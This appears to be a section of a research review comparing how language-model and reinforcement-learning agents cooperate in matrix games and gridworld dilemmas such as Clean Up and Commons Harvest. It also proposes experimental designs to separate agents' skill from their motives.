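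Contracts change the payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. If a contract makes any defector pay the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. A mediator announces a plan in advance and plays for anyone who delegates their choice to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player also delegates. The models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on them.

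In their written reasoning, the models most often justified their choices by citing their own payoff and what would be an equilibrium. Their cooperation is therefore evidence that they could recognize when cooperating benefited them, but it provides little evidence about whether they were generous.

The models cooperated more when games were repeated, but they didn't respond to the chance of another round as people do. When Tewolde and colleagues raised that chance from 70% to 90% in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation hardly changed. If a partner will either always defect or cooperate until the player defects and then defect forever, the increase lowers how confident the player must be in the second possibility for cooperation to be worthwhile, from 43% to 11%. Experienced human players cooperate much more when this threshold is so low. The models may have cooperated in any repeated prisoner's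 dilemma regardless of the odds, or they may have cooperated so often at 70% that there was little room for an increase.

In tests of reputation, models oddly cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. They also cooperated less when further interactions were more likely, even though a good reputation should be more valuable then. People cleaned more in Clean Up when others could identify them, so a gridworld that relies on reputation might sustain cooperation among people but not among these models.

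### Contributing when it can't help

A more recent paper, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), seems to show cooperation rather than the defection seen in *CoopEval*. In its game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

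If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each is left with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the risk. That is 28 when the risk is 30% and 4 when it is 90%, so a group should contribute nothing when the risk is below one half and meet the target when it is above. When the risk is zero, players lose every unit they contribute.

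Five models played the game: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five gave roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero. When asked separately which choice paid better, several models answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount in the game. Misunderstanding therefore can't fully explain their contributions.

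They also adapted poorly to their partners. In one version, the other five players were scripted never to contribute. A single player could put in at most 40 units, so the group could not reach 120. The best response was to give nothing, but no model did so consistently.

Part of the contrast with *CoopEval* comes from the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, whereas the basic prompt in the collective-risk game stated no personal goal and said the group "must" reach its target. When Huynh and colleagues added to the prompt that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from giving little at low risk to giving an equal share at high risk.

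This resembles the human experiments in which people contributed to groups of computers. In both cases, the experimenter can tell generous contributions from ones that benefit nobody only by removing the reason for giving. Six identical models that reach their group's target might be responding to the danger, or they might be splitting the target equally because that is an obvious choice given the numbers.

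### Matching people on average

Some researchers want to use language models as substitutes for human participants. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested this by comparing models with the people in Gracia-Lázaro's network experiment. Cooperation differed widely between the nine models they tried on the lattice, and they chose the one closest to the human average, a version of Meta's Llama 4. The table gives average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

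| | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, same neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Lattice, new neighbours every round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, new neighbours every round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, broadly as it did among people. Like people, the agents cooperated at similar rates on the two fixed networks. But they were much more alike than people were, except on the fixed uneven network. They also followed different rules, and after defecting, agents on the fixed lattice responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people.

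People cooperated more on both networks when they kept the same neighbours. For the agents, keeping the same neighbours raised cooperation by 5 points on the lattice but lowered it by 5 points on the uneven network. A researcher who used these agents to predict how lasting relationships affect people's cooperation would get the direction wrong on the uneven network.

Choosing the best of nine models also makes some agreement with the human average likely, even if none of the models decides as people do. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, the spread moved closer to the human one in most conditions, but the remaining agents still responded to their neighbours differently from how people do.

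### A shared resource without a map

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), lies between an economic game and a gridworld. In one of its scenarios, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, they decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most of the models tested exhausted the shared resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs.

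In GovSim, the agents share a changing resource, interact repeatedly and can talk, but they don't have to navigate a map or aim at anything. Collapse therefore can't come from poor navigation, though it can come from a mistake about how fast the fish multiply.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. They told the models to be either collective or selfish, using several synonyms for each. The code then played 20 rounds of a public goods game, a collective-risk game or a common-pool game.

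In the common-pool game, the stock recovers fully if everyone harvests with restraint, but if everyone harvests intensively in the same round, nothing is left for the rest of the game. Players see only how many others showed restraint in the previous round, so they can't single anyone out.

The researchers also simulated users who copy the model and attitude of people earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the groups did badly across the three games. This shows that the models can produce destructive strategies in a game with no map when they are told to be selfish and selfish strategies earn more. It doesn't show how the newer models would do in GovSim, where agents can talk and change their plans.

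### Clean Up with unknown tools

The most detailed gridworld results come from *OpenSocialJax*, which tested eight models in October 2026. Its version of Clean Up has waste in five colours and three shades. An agent makes a tool by visiting two stations in order. Of the 16 possible pairs of stations, only seven have any effect. One turns dark waste into medium, another turns medium into light, and the other five each clear light waste of a single colour. The useful pairs change from episode to episode, and there are more than 57 million possible sets of rules.

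Each team consisted of five copies of one model. They played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map with the same hidden rules, so an agent could use what it had learned in earlier trials. To help, the software kept a record of what each tool had done and a summary of each trial, including what the agent had seen others do. Each agent could also write notes to itself. Agents couldn't talk to one another, and each was told in its prompt that only the apples it ate itself would count.

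Most teams improved sharply after the first trial because they no longer had to test tools. The table shows when each team ate its first apple, how many station visits an agent needed per working tool in trials 2 to 5, and how each team's total cleaning changed between trials 2 and 5.

| Model | First apple, trial 1 (step) | First apple, trials 2–5 | Visits per working tool | Change in cleaning |
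|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157 | 47 | 1.9 | Slight fall |
| GPT-6-Sol | 145 | 74 | 2.2 | Fall |
| GPT-6-Luna | 142 | 94 | 2.6 | Fall |
| Gemma 4 31B | 170 | 75 | 2.3 | Steady |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 237 | 153 | 2.5 | Slight fall |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 209 | 179 | 2.2 | Fall |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 299 | 188 | 4.1 | Fall |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 390 | 257 | 20.8 | Rise |

The researchers measured how widely a team shared the cleaning by

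$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is agent *i*'s share of the waste that the team cleared. The result is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. If one agent does 60% and the others do 10% each, it is 2.5. This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning to make the tools.

A fall could mean that agents were free riding or that they had divided the work sensibly, and total cleaning helps distinguish the two. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma teams cleaned nearly as much in the last trial as in the second, and their returns stayed about the same or rose, which suggests specialisation. The GPT-6, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek teams cleaned noticeably less and earned less, which suggests free riding.

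In the second trial of one GPT-6-Luna episode, an agent cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing, while a teammate ate 39 apples without entering the river. An agent that ate well without cleaning had a reason to do the same next time. One wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." This makes sense for an agent trying to maximise its own apples, as long as its teammates don't do the same.

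### An orchard that every team exhausted

The Commons Harvest version also has hidden rules. Apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness, which determine their value and how quickly the tree recovers. However, the prompt includes the most important rule for conservation, which is that a patch stripped bare produces nothing more for the rest of the trial.

Every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Most teams did so early in every trial and didn't improve with experience. Their returns were close to those of a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can. Running out near the end wouldn't necessarily be a failure, since all the agents knew that a trial lasted 400 steps, and people on the harvesting grid sensibly agreed to collect everything in the final seconds.

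Claude Opus 5.5 teams kept their orchards alive much longer, especially in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded that restraint wouldn't benefit them, because others would take whatever they left. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do." The rivals were copies of the same model, and many reached the same conclusion. The agents had no way to talk, so they couldn't agree to hold back or find out whether the others would.

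Claude also earned the most, averaging a return of 13.5 compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. It took 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage, compared with 35% to 52% for the others, and averaged 0.84 points per apple. Dividing returns by points per apple gives about 16 apples per agent for Claude and about 14 for the other models, so most of Claude's advantage seems to come from picking apples at a better time rather than growing more of them.

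Better knowledge of the hidden values doesn't explain this advantage, because by the last trial Claude and DeepSeek agents each knew 76% of the values and GPT-6-Sol agents knew 78%. Picking too early may reflect poor planning, or a realistic judgment that one of four teammates might eat the apple before it ripens.

### One cooperative agent among four others

The researchers also put DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on one team. In Clean Up, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. Claude earned far less than it had on the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

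In the orchard, Claude learned in the early trials that the other agents were stripping the patches, and it stopped leaving apples to regrow. It still tried to eat them at their most valuable stage. The mixed team exhausted the orchard about as quickly as the less careful single-model teams, and Claude's return fell to the level of the other agents.

This fits the Schelling diagrams described earlier, in which an agent benefited from cooperating alone in Clean Up but not in the orchard, because a single agent can clean the river but can't stop four others from eating.

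*OpenSocialJax* describes Claude's cleaning as lowering its own return, but the comparison is with teams of five Claude agents. It doesn't show what Claude would have earned in the mixed team if it had stopped cleaning. If the river would then have filled up, cleaning may have been the best choice even for a selfish player. Replacing Claude's cleaning with harvesting partway through a trial and comparing its return would test this.

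All these results come from three episodes per team in each game, and each episode had its own map and hidden rules. That is enough to show a large difference, such as Claude's longer-lived orchards, but not to rank models with similar returns. The models also ran with different settings. DeepSeek, for example, ran without its reasoning mode because it often produced excessively long answers.

### People and GPT-4 in the same orchard

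*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language-model agents in Commons Harvest. The orchard had six trees and up to 64 apples, and a tree disappeared permanently once someone took its last apple. A program that harvested without restraint played alongside each group. The researchers also removed apples at random between one and three times per episode. Some groups could communicate, people by short voice messages and agents by text.

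People left more apples and trees intact than the agents did, with or without communication. Communication made only a modest difference to people but helped the agents considerably, though not enough to match people. Both groups reached apples at a similar rate, so the researchers suggest that people left the last apple on a tree and the agents took it.

The researchers then gave people episodes four times as long, with slower regrowth, and about 60% of the trees survived. They didn't run this version with the agents, which had already depleted the trees in the shorter episodes before step 250.

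These people did better without talking than the groups on Janssen's harvesting grid, who emptied it within about 90 seconds. One reason may be that "leave one apple on each tree" is an easy rule to discover and follow alone, while the grid had no such obvious limit on how many tokens to take.

The agents ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. Software also turned each agent's view into a grid of characters and then into a short description, which could have lost details that people noticed at a glance. The measure of success favours restraint because it rewards apples and trees that remain on the map, including apples that nobody will ever eat. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues argue that the weaknesses may apply to other agents built in a similar way. The early collapses in *OpenSocialJax* are consistent with this, but its agents faced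 hidden rules and there was no human comparison group.

### Selfish or lost?

A language model can fail in a spatial environment without being selfish. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, play Clean Up by choosing elementary actions such as moving, turning and firing. In 5,250 decisions, it fired the cleaning beam 95.8% of the time and never turned. In one case, it faced west while the only visible dirt lay to the north. Its groups ate no apples, even though the model was almost perfectly cooperative if judged by its number of cleaning actions.

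The researchers then replaced the elementary actions with a menu of short tasks, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple", which a separate program turned into movements. In Commons Harvest, this change raised the untrained model's score from 0 to 76.6 apples per group, and training with the menu raised it to 95.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the game easier to play, which did not change the model's preferences.

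In Clean Up, the untrained model scored zero even with the menu. Training raised the score to about 93 apples, but only when each agent had its own set of adjustable weights. Agents that shared one set couldn't settle into separate roles as cleaners and eaters, and their score stayed near zero.

All the agents were trained on the group's total reward, so this didn't test whether they would sacrifice anything for others. The results do show that reward can be a poor measure of cooperation. In a cooking game where either of two cooks could make soup alone, the pair scored well even though one did all the work and the other stood idle. In Commons Harvest, training helped more patches survive but hardly changed the harvest.

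Skill also affects the results in *OpenSocialJax*. Qwen3.5-4B agents visited about 21 stations for every working tool they made, when two visits are normally enough, so if they cleaned little, we can't conclude that they preferred to eat. Across all the models, agents that knew two or three tools cleaned about 15.6 cells per 100 steps of work, compared with 9.3 for agents that knew one.

Motives also affected earnings, at least for one model. When GPT-6-Luna played every role for the Schelling diagrams, teams told to care about the group earned more in both games than teams told to care about themselves. Both kinds of team had the same abilities, so skill can't explain the difference. This comparison is therefore more informative about motives than a ranking of eight models that differ in both skill and motives.

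Researchers can also reduce this problem by asking a model for a strategy instead of a move. Willis and colleagues have each model describe its plan before writing any code, partly so that mistakes in reading the game's history don't look like selfishness. Mao and Perrault describe 2026 gridworld work by Víctor Gallego in which a frontier model writes whole policies in Python and receives feedback on how the group is doing. A written policy can still contain errors, but a researcher can read it to see whether an agent that never cleaned had planned to.

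### Has the model seen this game before?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that recognises the game might repeat a textbook answer or imitate the players in published experiments instead of working out what to do. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that the reason might be the game's simplicity or its frequent appearance in training text, but their experiment can't show which.

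Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make models less likely to recognise the game. The payoffs of 7, 10 and 0 stayed the same, so a model could still work out the kind of game from them. Running the same agents with the familiar labels would show whether the colours made any difference.

Huynh and colleagues removed their game's name and its references to climate and disaster, and the models still contributed when the risk was zero, so the name alone probably didn't cause the contributions. But the group size, starting money, number of rounds and target match those of a well-known human experiment that Milinski and colleagues published in 2008, so the numbers might still be familiar to the models.

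The zero-risk condition keeps the familiar form of the game but makes contributing nothing the choice with the highest payoff. Four of the five models still contributed, so their choices were not a response to the payoffs. They may have recognised the game and given its usual answer, or they may have followed a general norm of doing one's share.

Hidden rules give gridworlds some protection against memorisation, because no model can have memorised the solutions to 57 million sets of tools. But the *OpenSocialJax* prompt calls its cleaning game "Clean Up" and states that cleaning helps everyone, so a model may recognise the dilemma even though it must still discover the tools. Published papers on Clean Up describe free riding at length, so an agent that writes about relying on others to clean could have learned this from its teammates, from those papers, or from both.

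### The same model in both tests

No study in this section tests the same models in both a gridworld and a matrix game with matched payoffs. The models that defect in *CoopEval* are not the ones that stop cleaning in *OpenSocialJax*, and the games also differ in payoffs, length and hidden information. Comparing the results therefore doesn't show whether a model behaves consistently across the two kinds of game or whether the map changes its behaviour.

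The Schelling diagrams in *OpenSocialJax* give the average returns for every mix of cooperators and defectors, which is most of what a matched experiment would need. A researcher could put these returns in a payoff table and have five copies of GPT-6-Luna choose between "clean" and "harvest" for five rounds, with the same notes between rounds and no communication. The instructions would have to state the same personal goal in both versions.

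If the agents also cleaned less from round to round in the table version, their free riding in the gridworld would probably not depend on navigation or hidden tools. If they kept cleaning in the table version, the researcher would still have to find out which feature of the gridworld had stopped them. A third version could help. It would describe the river and orchard in words, as GovSim does with its lake, and each agent would decide how many hours to spend at each. The river would still get dirty and the apples would still take time to grow, but the agents would not have to move around or aim.

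## How much experimental control is lost in a spatial environment, and how can it be regained?

An experimenter can raise the temptation payoff in a prisoner's dilemma from 4 to 5 without changing anything else, but most changes to a gridworld affect several things at once. Players in a gridworld also differ in how well they can do what they intend, and researchers usually can't calculate how a rational player would behave. Researchers can regain much of this control with careful tests, or with designs that combine a map with a payoff table.

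### Three reasons not to clean

A player may rarely clean the river because it is unwilling, aims badly, or has not discovered that cleaning makes apples grow. The cleaning rate alone does not distinguish these causes. Leibo and colleagues point out that players often learn whether to cooperate while still learning how.

In *OpenSocialJax*, the notes of language-model agents can help distinguish free riding from failed attempts to cooperate. After its second trial, one GPT-6-Sol agent wrote, "I cleared none despite eight shots. Let them handle most cleaning while I harvest." If it then stopped cleaning, it would look like a free rider, even though it had tried to clean and failed. A GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to make a tool quickly and clear a particular stretch of river, but cleared nothing in the next trial. Written plans are weak evidence of what drives a model's actions, but they provide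 information that a count of cleaned cells does not.

Software can produce the same confusion. In *OpenSocialJax*, an agent stands still for a step if the software can't read its reply. In an early version of Mao and Perrault's cooking game, the menu let each cook deliver soup only to the nearest serving station. One cook could reach a station, but the nearest one was in the half of the kitchen it couldn't reach, so every delivery failed and an observer might have called the cook lazy.

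### One setting, several changes

Suppose a researcher wants to make apples scarcer in Commons Harvest. In the version described earlier, an apple with at least three neighbours grows back with probability *p* = 0.025 per step. If a learning agent discounts rewards by 1% per step (γ = 0.99), the apple that will grow back is worth this much to it now:

$$\frac{p\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)} \approx 0.71$$

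Halving *p* lowers this value to 0.55, so agents have less reason to protect the patch. Apples also become sparser, so agents spend more time walking. Rewards arrive less often, which gives agents less feedback to learn from. If the agents now overharvest, any of these changes could be the cause.

Settings can also change one another's effects. In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more. But Leibo and colleagues found that when apples were very plentiful, even these agents didn't learn to attack, because one agent couldn't pick apples fast enough to benefit from having them all to itself. A researcher who tested only with plentiful apples would wrongly conclude that the weight agents give to future rewards has no effect on how much they attack.

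Changing the points often gives more experimental control than changing the landscape. A small bonus for each cell cleaned makes cleaning less of a sacrifice without changing the distance to the river or the rate at which dirt appears. However, the bonus may also help learning agents discover cleaning, because it rewards them immediately. This effect matters less for people who have read the rules.

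Conversely, researchers can change the layout while keeping the resource the same, as Perolat and colleagues did when they moved the walls but not the apples. Walls make some walks longer, so it would help to have one player harvest alone on each map first. If a lone player does equally well on all of them, longer walks probably don't explain differences between groups.

Mao and Perrault trained agents to make soup in two kitchens. In the first, each cook could reach everything needed. In the second, one cook had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. When the agents from the first kitchen were tested alone, one still delivered four soups and the other two. Agents from the second kitchen delivered none alone and about 7.6 as a pair, so the deliveries showed that the cooks were working together only in the second kitchen.

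### Rational play without an equilibrium

When researchers have no calculated equilibrium to compare against, they use programs as benchmarks. The greedy apple-eating program in *OpenSocialJax* shows the reward from a simple greedy strategy, but a more patient selfish player might earn more.

A researcher can get closer to an equilibrium test by freezing the policies of four of five trained players and training a replacement for the fifth that is rewarded only for the apples it collects. If the replacement earns more than the original player did in the same position, the group was not in equilibrium. If it doesn't, there may be no better policy, or the training may have failed to find one. If several other learning algorithms also fail to find a better policy, it is more likely that none exists, but this doesn't prove it.

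### Algorithms, seeds and reward scales

Agents with the same goal can behave very differently under different learning algorithms. When Guo and colleagues trained agents in Clean Up on the group's total reward, agents that learned independently cleaned about 110 river tiles. Agents trained with value decomposition, which estimates the team's future reward as a sum of separate estimates for each agent, cleaned only about 14, close to the selfish agents' 9. Judging by cleaning alone, an observer would mistake the value-decomposition agents for free riders, even though they were trained on the group's reward.

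Results also vary between runs of the same algorithm. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines its chance events, such as the agents' starting weights. The averages given earlier for Clean Up with reward sharing, 1,780 at a weight of 0.5 and 1,310 at 0.75, had standard deviations between runs of 340 and 410. If these figures are accurate, the number of runs per condition needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

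$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(340^2+410^2)}{(1780-1310)^2} \approx 10$$

where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for a test at the 5% level. Agapiou and colleagues used three training runs per environment for each algorithm in their benchmark, which is enough to detect only larger differences.

Estimating how much results vary between training runs requires training more agents, not just running more test episodes. Mao and Perrault tested one trained team in 20 episodes of Clean Up and estimated its average harvest at 93 apples, with a 95% interval from 86 to 101. As they note, this interval covers only variation between test episodes. When they trained another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, five times, its harvest averaged 106 apples with a standard deviation of 51 across runs, so a narrow interval from one run would have been a poor guide to the harvest in another.

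Even the units of reward can affect behavior. Multiplying every payoff in a matrix game by ten leaves its equilibria unchanged, but rescaling rewards does affect the agents described earlier that have a preferred angle between their own reward and other players' rewards. The angle depends on the ratio of the rewards, so if every apple is worth 10 points instead of 1, the penalty for missing the preferred angle stays the same while each apple counts ten times as much. These agents in effect become more selfish, although the dilemma hasn't changed. The inequity-aversion formula avoids this problem because its penalties grow with the rewards.

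### Testing skill before cooperation

Before interpreting players' behaviour, researchers should estimate the payoffs to cooperators and defectors to check that the game is a social dilemma. They should repeat this check whenever they change the map or the rules. They can then test whether players have the skills to cooperate.

A single-player version of Clean Up is a good test of whether a player is able to clean, because even a selfish player should clean when they get all the benefits. A player who cleans alone can evidently aim and understands, or has learned, what cleaning does. If they stop cleaning in a group, lack of skill is no longer a good explanation. However, one player must be able to keep the river clean enough, and Guo and colleagues' version needs three cleaners.

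Players who fail need more practice or easier controls, but practice alone may not help. After Mao and Perrault trained their small language model on elementary actions, it fired the cleaning beam even more often than before, in 98.4% of its actions, and its teams still ate no apples. Their menu of tasks worked better. However, a menu can introduce bias because models tend to favour option A, so Mao and Perrault shuffled the letters of the options at every decision.

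Once players have the skills, scripted partners can help reveal their motives. Suppose a player joins four programs that always clean, four that never clean, or four that clean only while the player does. The programs that always clean are slow enough that a fifth cleaner would still help the group. A skilled player should then behave as follows:

| The four partners | A selfish player | A conditional cooperator |
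|---|---|---|
| Always clean | Eats | Cleans |
| Never clean | Cleans, if cleaning alone pays | Eats |
| Clean only while the player does | Cleans, if the extra apples are worth it | Cleans |

The predictions in the first two rows are opposite, so averaging a player's cleaning rate across all partners would hide the difference. However, people may treat a program differently from a person, and a script can respond only in ways its designer anticipated. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest measuring the background players' rewards, which would reveal an agent that does well at their expense.

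### Tokens on a map, payoffs from a table

Melting Pot includes a family of environments called "in the matrix", which work like the SocialJax token game described earlier. Each kind of token on the map stands for one choice in a matrix game, and a payoff table determines the rewards from each encounter. Agapiou and colleagues provide versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt, Chicken and several other games.

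The software treats a player's mix of tokens as a mixed strategy, meaning that it chooses each action with a certain probability. In the prisoner's dilemma that Guo and colleagues use, R = 3, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 1. If a fraction *x* of your tokens are green ("cooperate") and a fraction *y* of the other player's are, your payoff is

$$3xy - x(1-y) + 5(1-x)y + (1-x)(1-y) = 1 - 2x + 4y$$

Carrying only green tokens instead of only red ones therefore lowers your score by 2 points and raises the other player's by 4, whatever they are carrying. Two players who each carry half green and half red get 2 points each, halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

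Only the proportions of green and red tokens matter, so a player with one green token and no red ones cooperates as fully as a player with ten green and no red. The number of green tokens is therefore a poor measure of cooperation. Guo and colleagues' agents earned the most when another player's point counted half as much as their own. With that weighting, they collected fewer green tokens than selfish agents (about 50 compared with 59), possibly because they spent less time gathering before each encounter.

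The main advantage of this design is that researchers set the payoffs for each encounter directly. They can replace a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt on the same map, or move the walls without changing the payoffs. But the payoffs for a whole episode still depend on how often players meet.

In Guo and colleagues' version, both players return to set locations after an encounter and can't move for 10 to 100 steps. Suppose this wait averages 55 steps and gathering tokens takes another 45 (an invented figure). Two cooperators then meet ten times in 1,000 steps and earn 30 points each. If the green tokens are further away and take 95 steps to gather, the players meet six or seven times and earn about 20 points each, a third less under the same payoff table.

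Players can also try to avoid one another, which the matrix doesn't allow. A cooperator loses 1 point to a defector but scores 0 if they never meet, so running away may be the better choice. Researchers could remove this option by making encounters happen at set times.

The rules for encounters also differ between versions. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes the original collection, in which players can't see what others are carrying. Most of these environments have eight players, so each player has to decide whom to approach. Only the loser's tokens reset after an encounter, so a successful defector can go straight to the next victim while the loser starts gathering again. Guo and colleagues reset both players, which removes that advantage without changing the payoff table.

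Unlike Clean Up and Commons Harvest, this hybrid design has no river to keep clean or orchard to preserve, and cooperating affects payoffs only at the moment of the encounter. It can show how searching for tokens and watching others affect cooperation, but it provides little evidence about how a group looks after a shared resource.

### The Coin Game

The Coin Game is one of the simplest gridworld dilemmas. Two players share a room where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. Guo and colleagues credit the game to Lerer and Peysakhovich.

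Suppose 80 coins of each colour appear, the players are equally quick, and walking takes no time. If both take only their own colour, each earns 80 points. If both take every coin they can, each collects 40 of each colour but loses 2 points for each of the 40 coins of their own colour that the other takes, and so ends with zero. If only one takes both colours, that player collects 80 coins of their own colour and 40 of the other's.

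| Points to you | The other takes only their own colour | The other takes both colours |
|---|---|---|
| You take only your own colour | 80 | −40 |
| You take both colours | 120 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it is much easier to learn than Clean Up. The harm happens as soon as a player takes the wrong coin, and players don't need tools or long-term plans. They still have to find coins and reach them first.

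The game also lets researchers separate skill from motive, because the total number of coins measures skill and their colours give some evidence of motive. Guo and colleagues' selfish agents collected about 101 coins of their own colours and earned 39 points between them. Each of those coins adds a point to the pair's total and each coin of the wrong colour subtracts one, so the agents must also have taken about 62 of the wrong colour, for a total of about 163. Agents with a fully shared reward collected about 164, nearly all of their own colours. If the selfish agents' coin count and score come from the same runs, the two kinds of agent were about equally good at finding coins and differed in which ones they took.

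Even a selfish player has a reason to take coins of their own colour first, because they lose 2 points each time the other player takes one. A mild preference for one's own colour is therefore not evidence of concern for the other player.

### One dilemma in four versions

A matched experiment could use these designs to find out which feature of a gridworld changes cooperation. Starting with the full gridworld would be easiest, because researchers can put any numbers in a payoff table but can't easily make a river and an orchard produce particular payoffs.

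They could take a two-player version of Clean Up and divide it into ten short periods, with the map reset after each one. Scripted cooperators and defectors would play each other to give R, S, T and P for one period. If these values form a prisoner's dilemma, the researchers would use them in the other three versions:

1. **One-shot matrix.** Two players each choose once how much to cooperate, from 0% to 100%. The payoffs are ten times as large, so that the total at stake is the same as in the other versions.
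2. **Repeated matrix.** The same two players make this choice in ten rounds.
3. **Hybrid.** The same two players gather green and red tokens on a map and meet exactly ten times. Both colours are equally easy to reach.
4. **Full gridworld.** The same two players clean and harvest for ten periods.

Different participants would play each version, because experience with one could affect how they play another. Participants in the hybrid and the full gridworld would first have to pass a single-player test of the skills they need.

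| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot and repeated matrix | Players can respond to earlier choices | The payoff table and full information |
| Repeated matrix and hybrid | Players move, see part of the map and can watch each other gather tokens | The partner, the number of encounters and the payoffs for each one |
| Hybrid and full gridworld | Payoffs come from a changing resource, with no table to look up | The partner, the number of periods and the average payoffs to full cooperation and defection |

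The first comparison isolates the effect of repetition, and the second isolates the effect of the map as a whole. The map combines several features, so if cooperation falls in the hybrid, variants could narrow down the cause. One could show players the whole map, another could let them click on a token and have the software walk them to it, and a third could hide the partner's tokens. A one-shot hybrid would show whether the map has the same effect without repetition. Melting Pot already includes a one-shot hybrid, though for a version of rock-paper-scissors.

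The third comparison measures the combined influence of the shared resource and the need to work out its effects. To separate the two, the researchers could tell some players in the full gridworld the measured payoffs and leave others to discover them. If only the uninformed players cooperate less than players in the hybrid, lack of information is probably the reason.

The four versions also need a common measure of cooperation, since a count of cleaned cells has no equivalent in a matrix game. One solution is to measure what a player's behaviour is worth to a scripted partner. The partner would decide at the start of each period whether to cooperate, based on the previous period, and not change course until the next. If the partner earns *V* in that period, the player's cooperation is

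$$k = \frac{V - V_D}{V_C - V_D}$$

where $V_D$ and $V_C$ are what the partner would earn on average, behaving the same way, with a scripted defector and a scripted cooperator. A score of 0 means the player was worth no more to the partner than the defector, and 1 means they were worth as much as the cooperator. In the two matrix versions, *k* is exactly the percentage that the player chose, and in the hybrid it is the share of green tokens. In the full gridworld it also depends on skill and luck, which is another reason to test skill first.

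### Speed, cost and repeatability

Running many seeds with learning agents now takes far less time. SocialJax uses JAX, a programming library that can run thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. Guo and colleagues measured SocialJax's speed in steps per second with players that acted at random, on a machine with one Nvidia A100 processor and 14 CPU cores.

| Environment | Original, one copy | JAX, one copy | JAX, 4,096 copies |
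|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |
| Commons Harvest | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with tokens | 4,500 | 2,200 | 2,700,000 |
| Coin Game | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3,400,000 |

A billion steps of Clean Up would take about four days at the first speed and 27 minutes at the last. Training takes longer than random play, but the speedup is still large. Guo and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps in the Coin Game in under three hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training software. Ten seeds would therefore take a little over a day instead of the two months or more needed in Melting Pot.

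A single copy of an environment runs more slowly in JAX than in the original software. The new suites therefore don't speed up experiments where one group of people plays one game, and they barely speed up experiments with language models, where most of the time is spent waiting for the models' replies.

An episode of *OpenSocialJax* needs up to 10,000 replies, one from each of five agents at each of up to 2,000 steps. A five-round matrix game in which five agents choose between "clean" and "harvest" would need 25. Suppose each reply uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at $1 and $5 per million tokens (all invented figures). A reply then costs 0.75 cents, so a gridworld episode costs up to $75 and the matrix game about 19 cents. Testing eight models in ten episodes each would cost up to $6,000 in the gridworld and $15 in the matrix game. Having agents choose from a menu of tasks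 reduces the cost. Mao and Perrault's agents needed a reply on only about 40% of steps in Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

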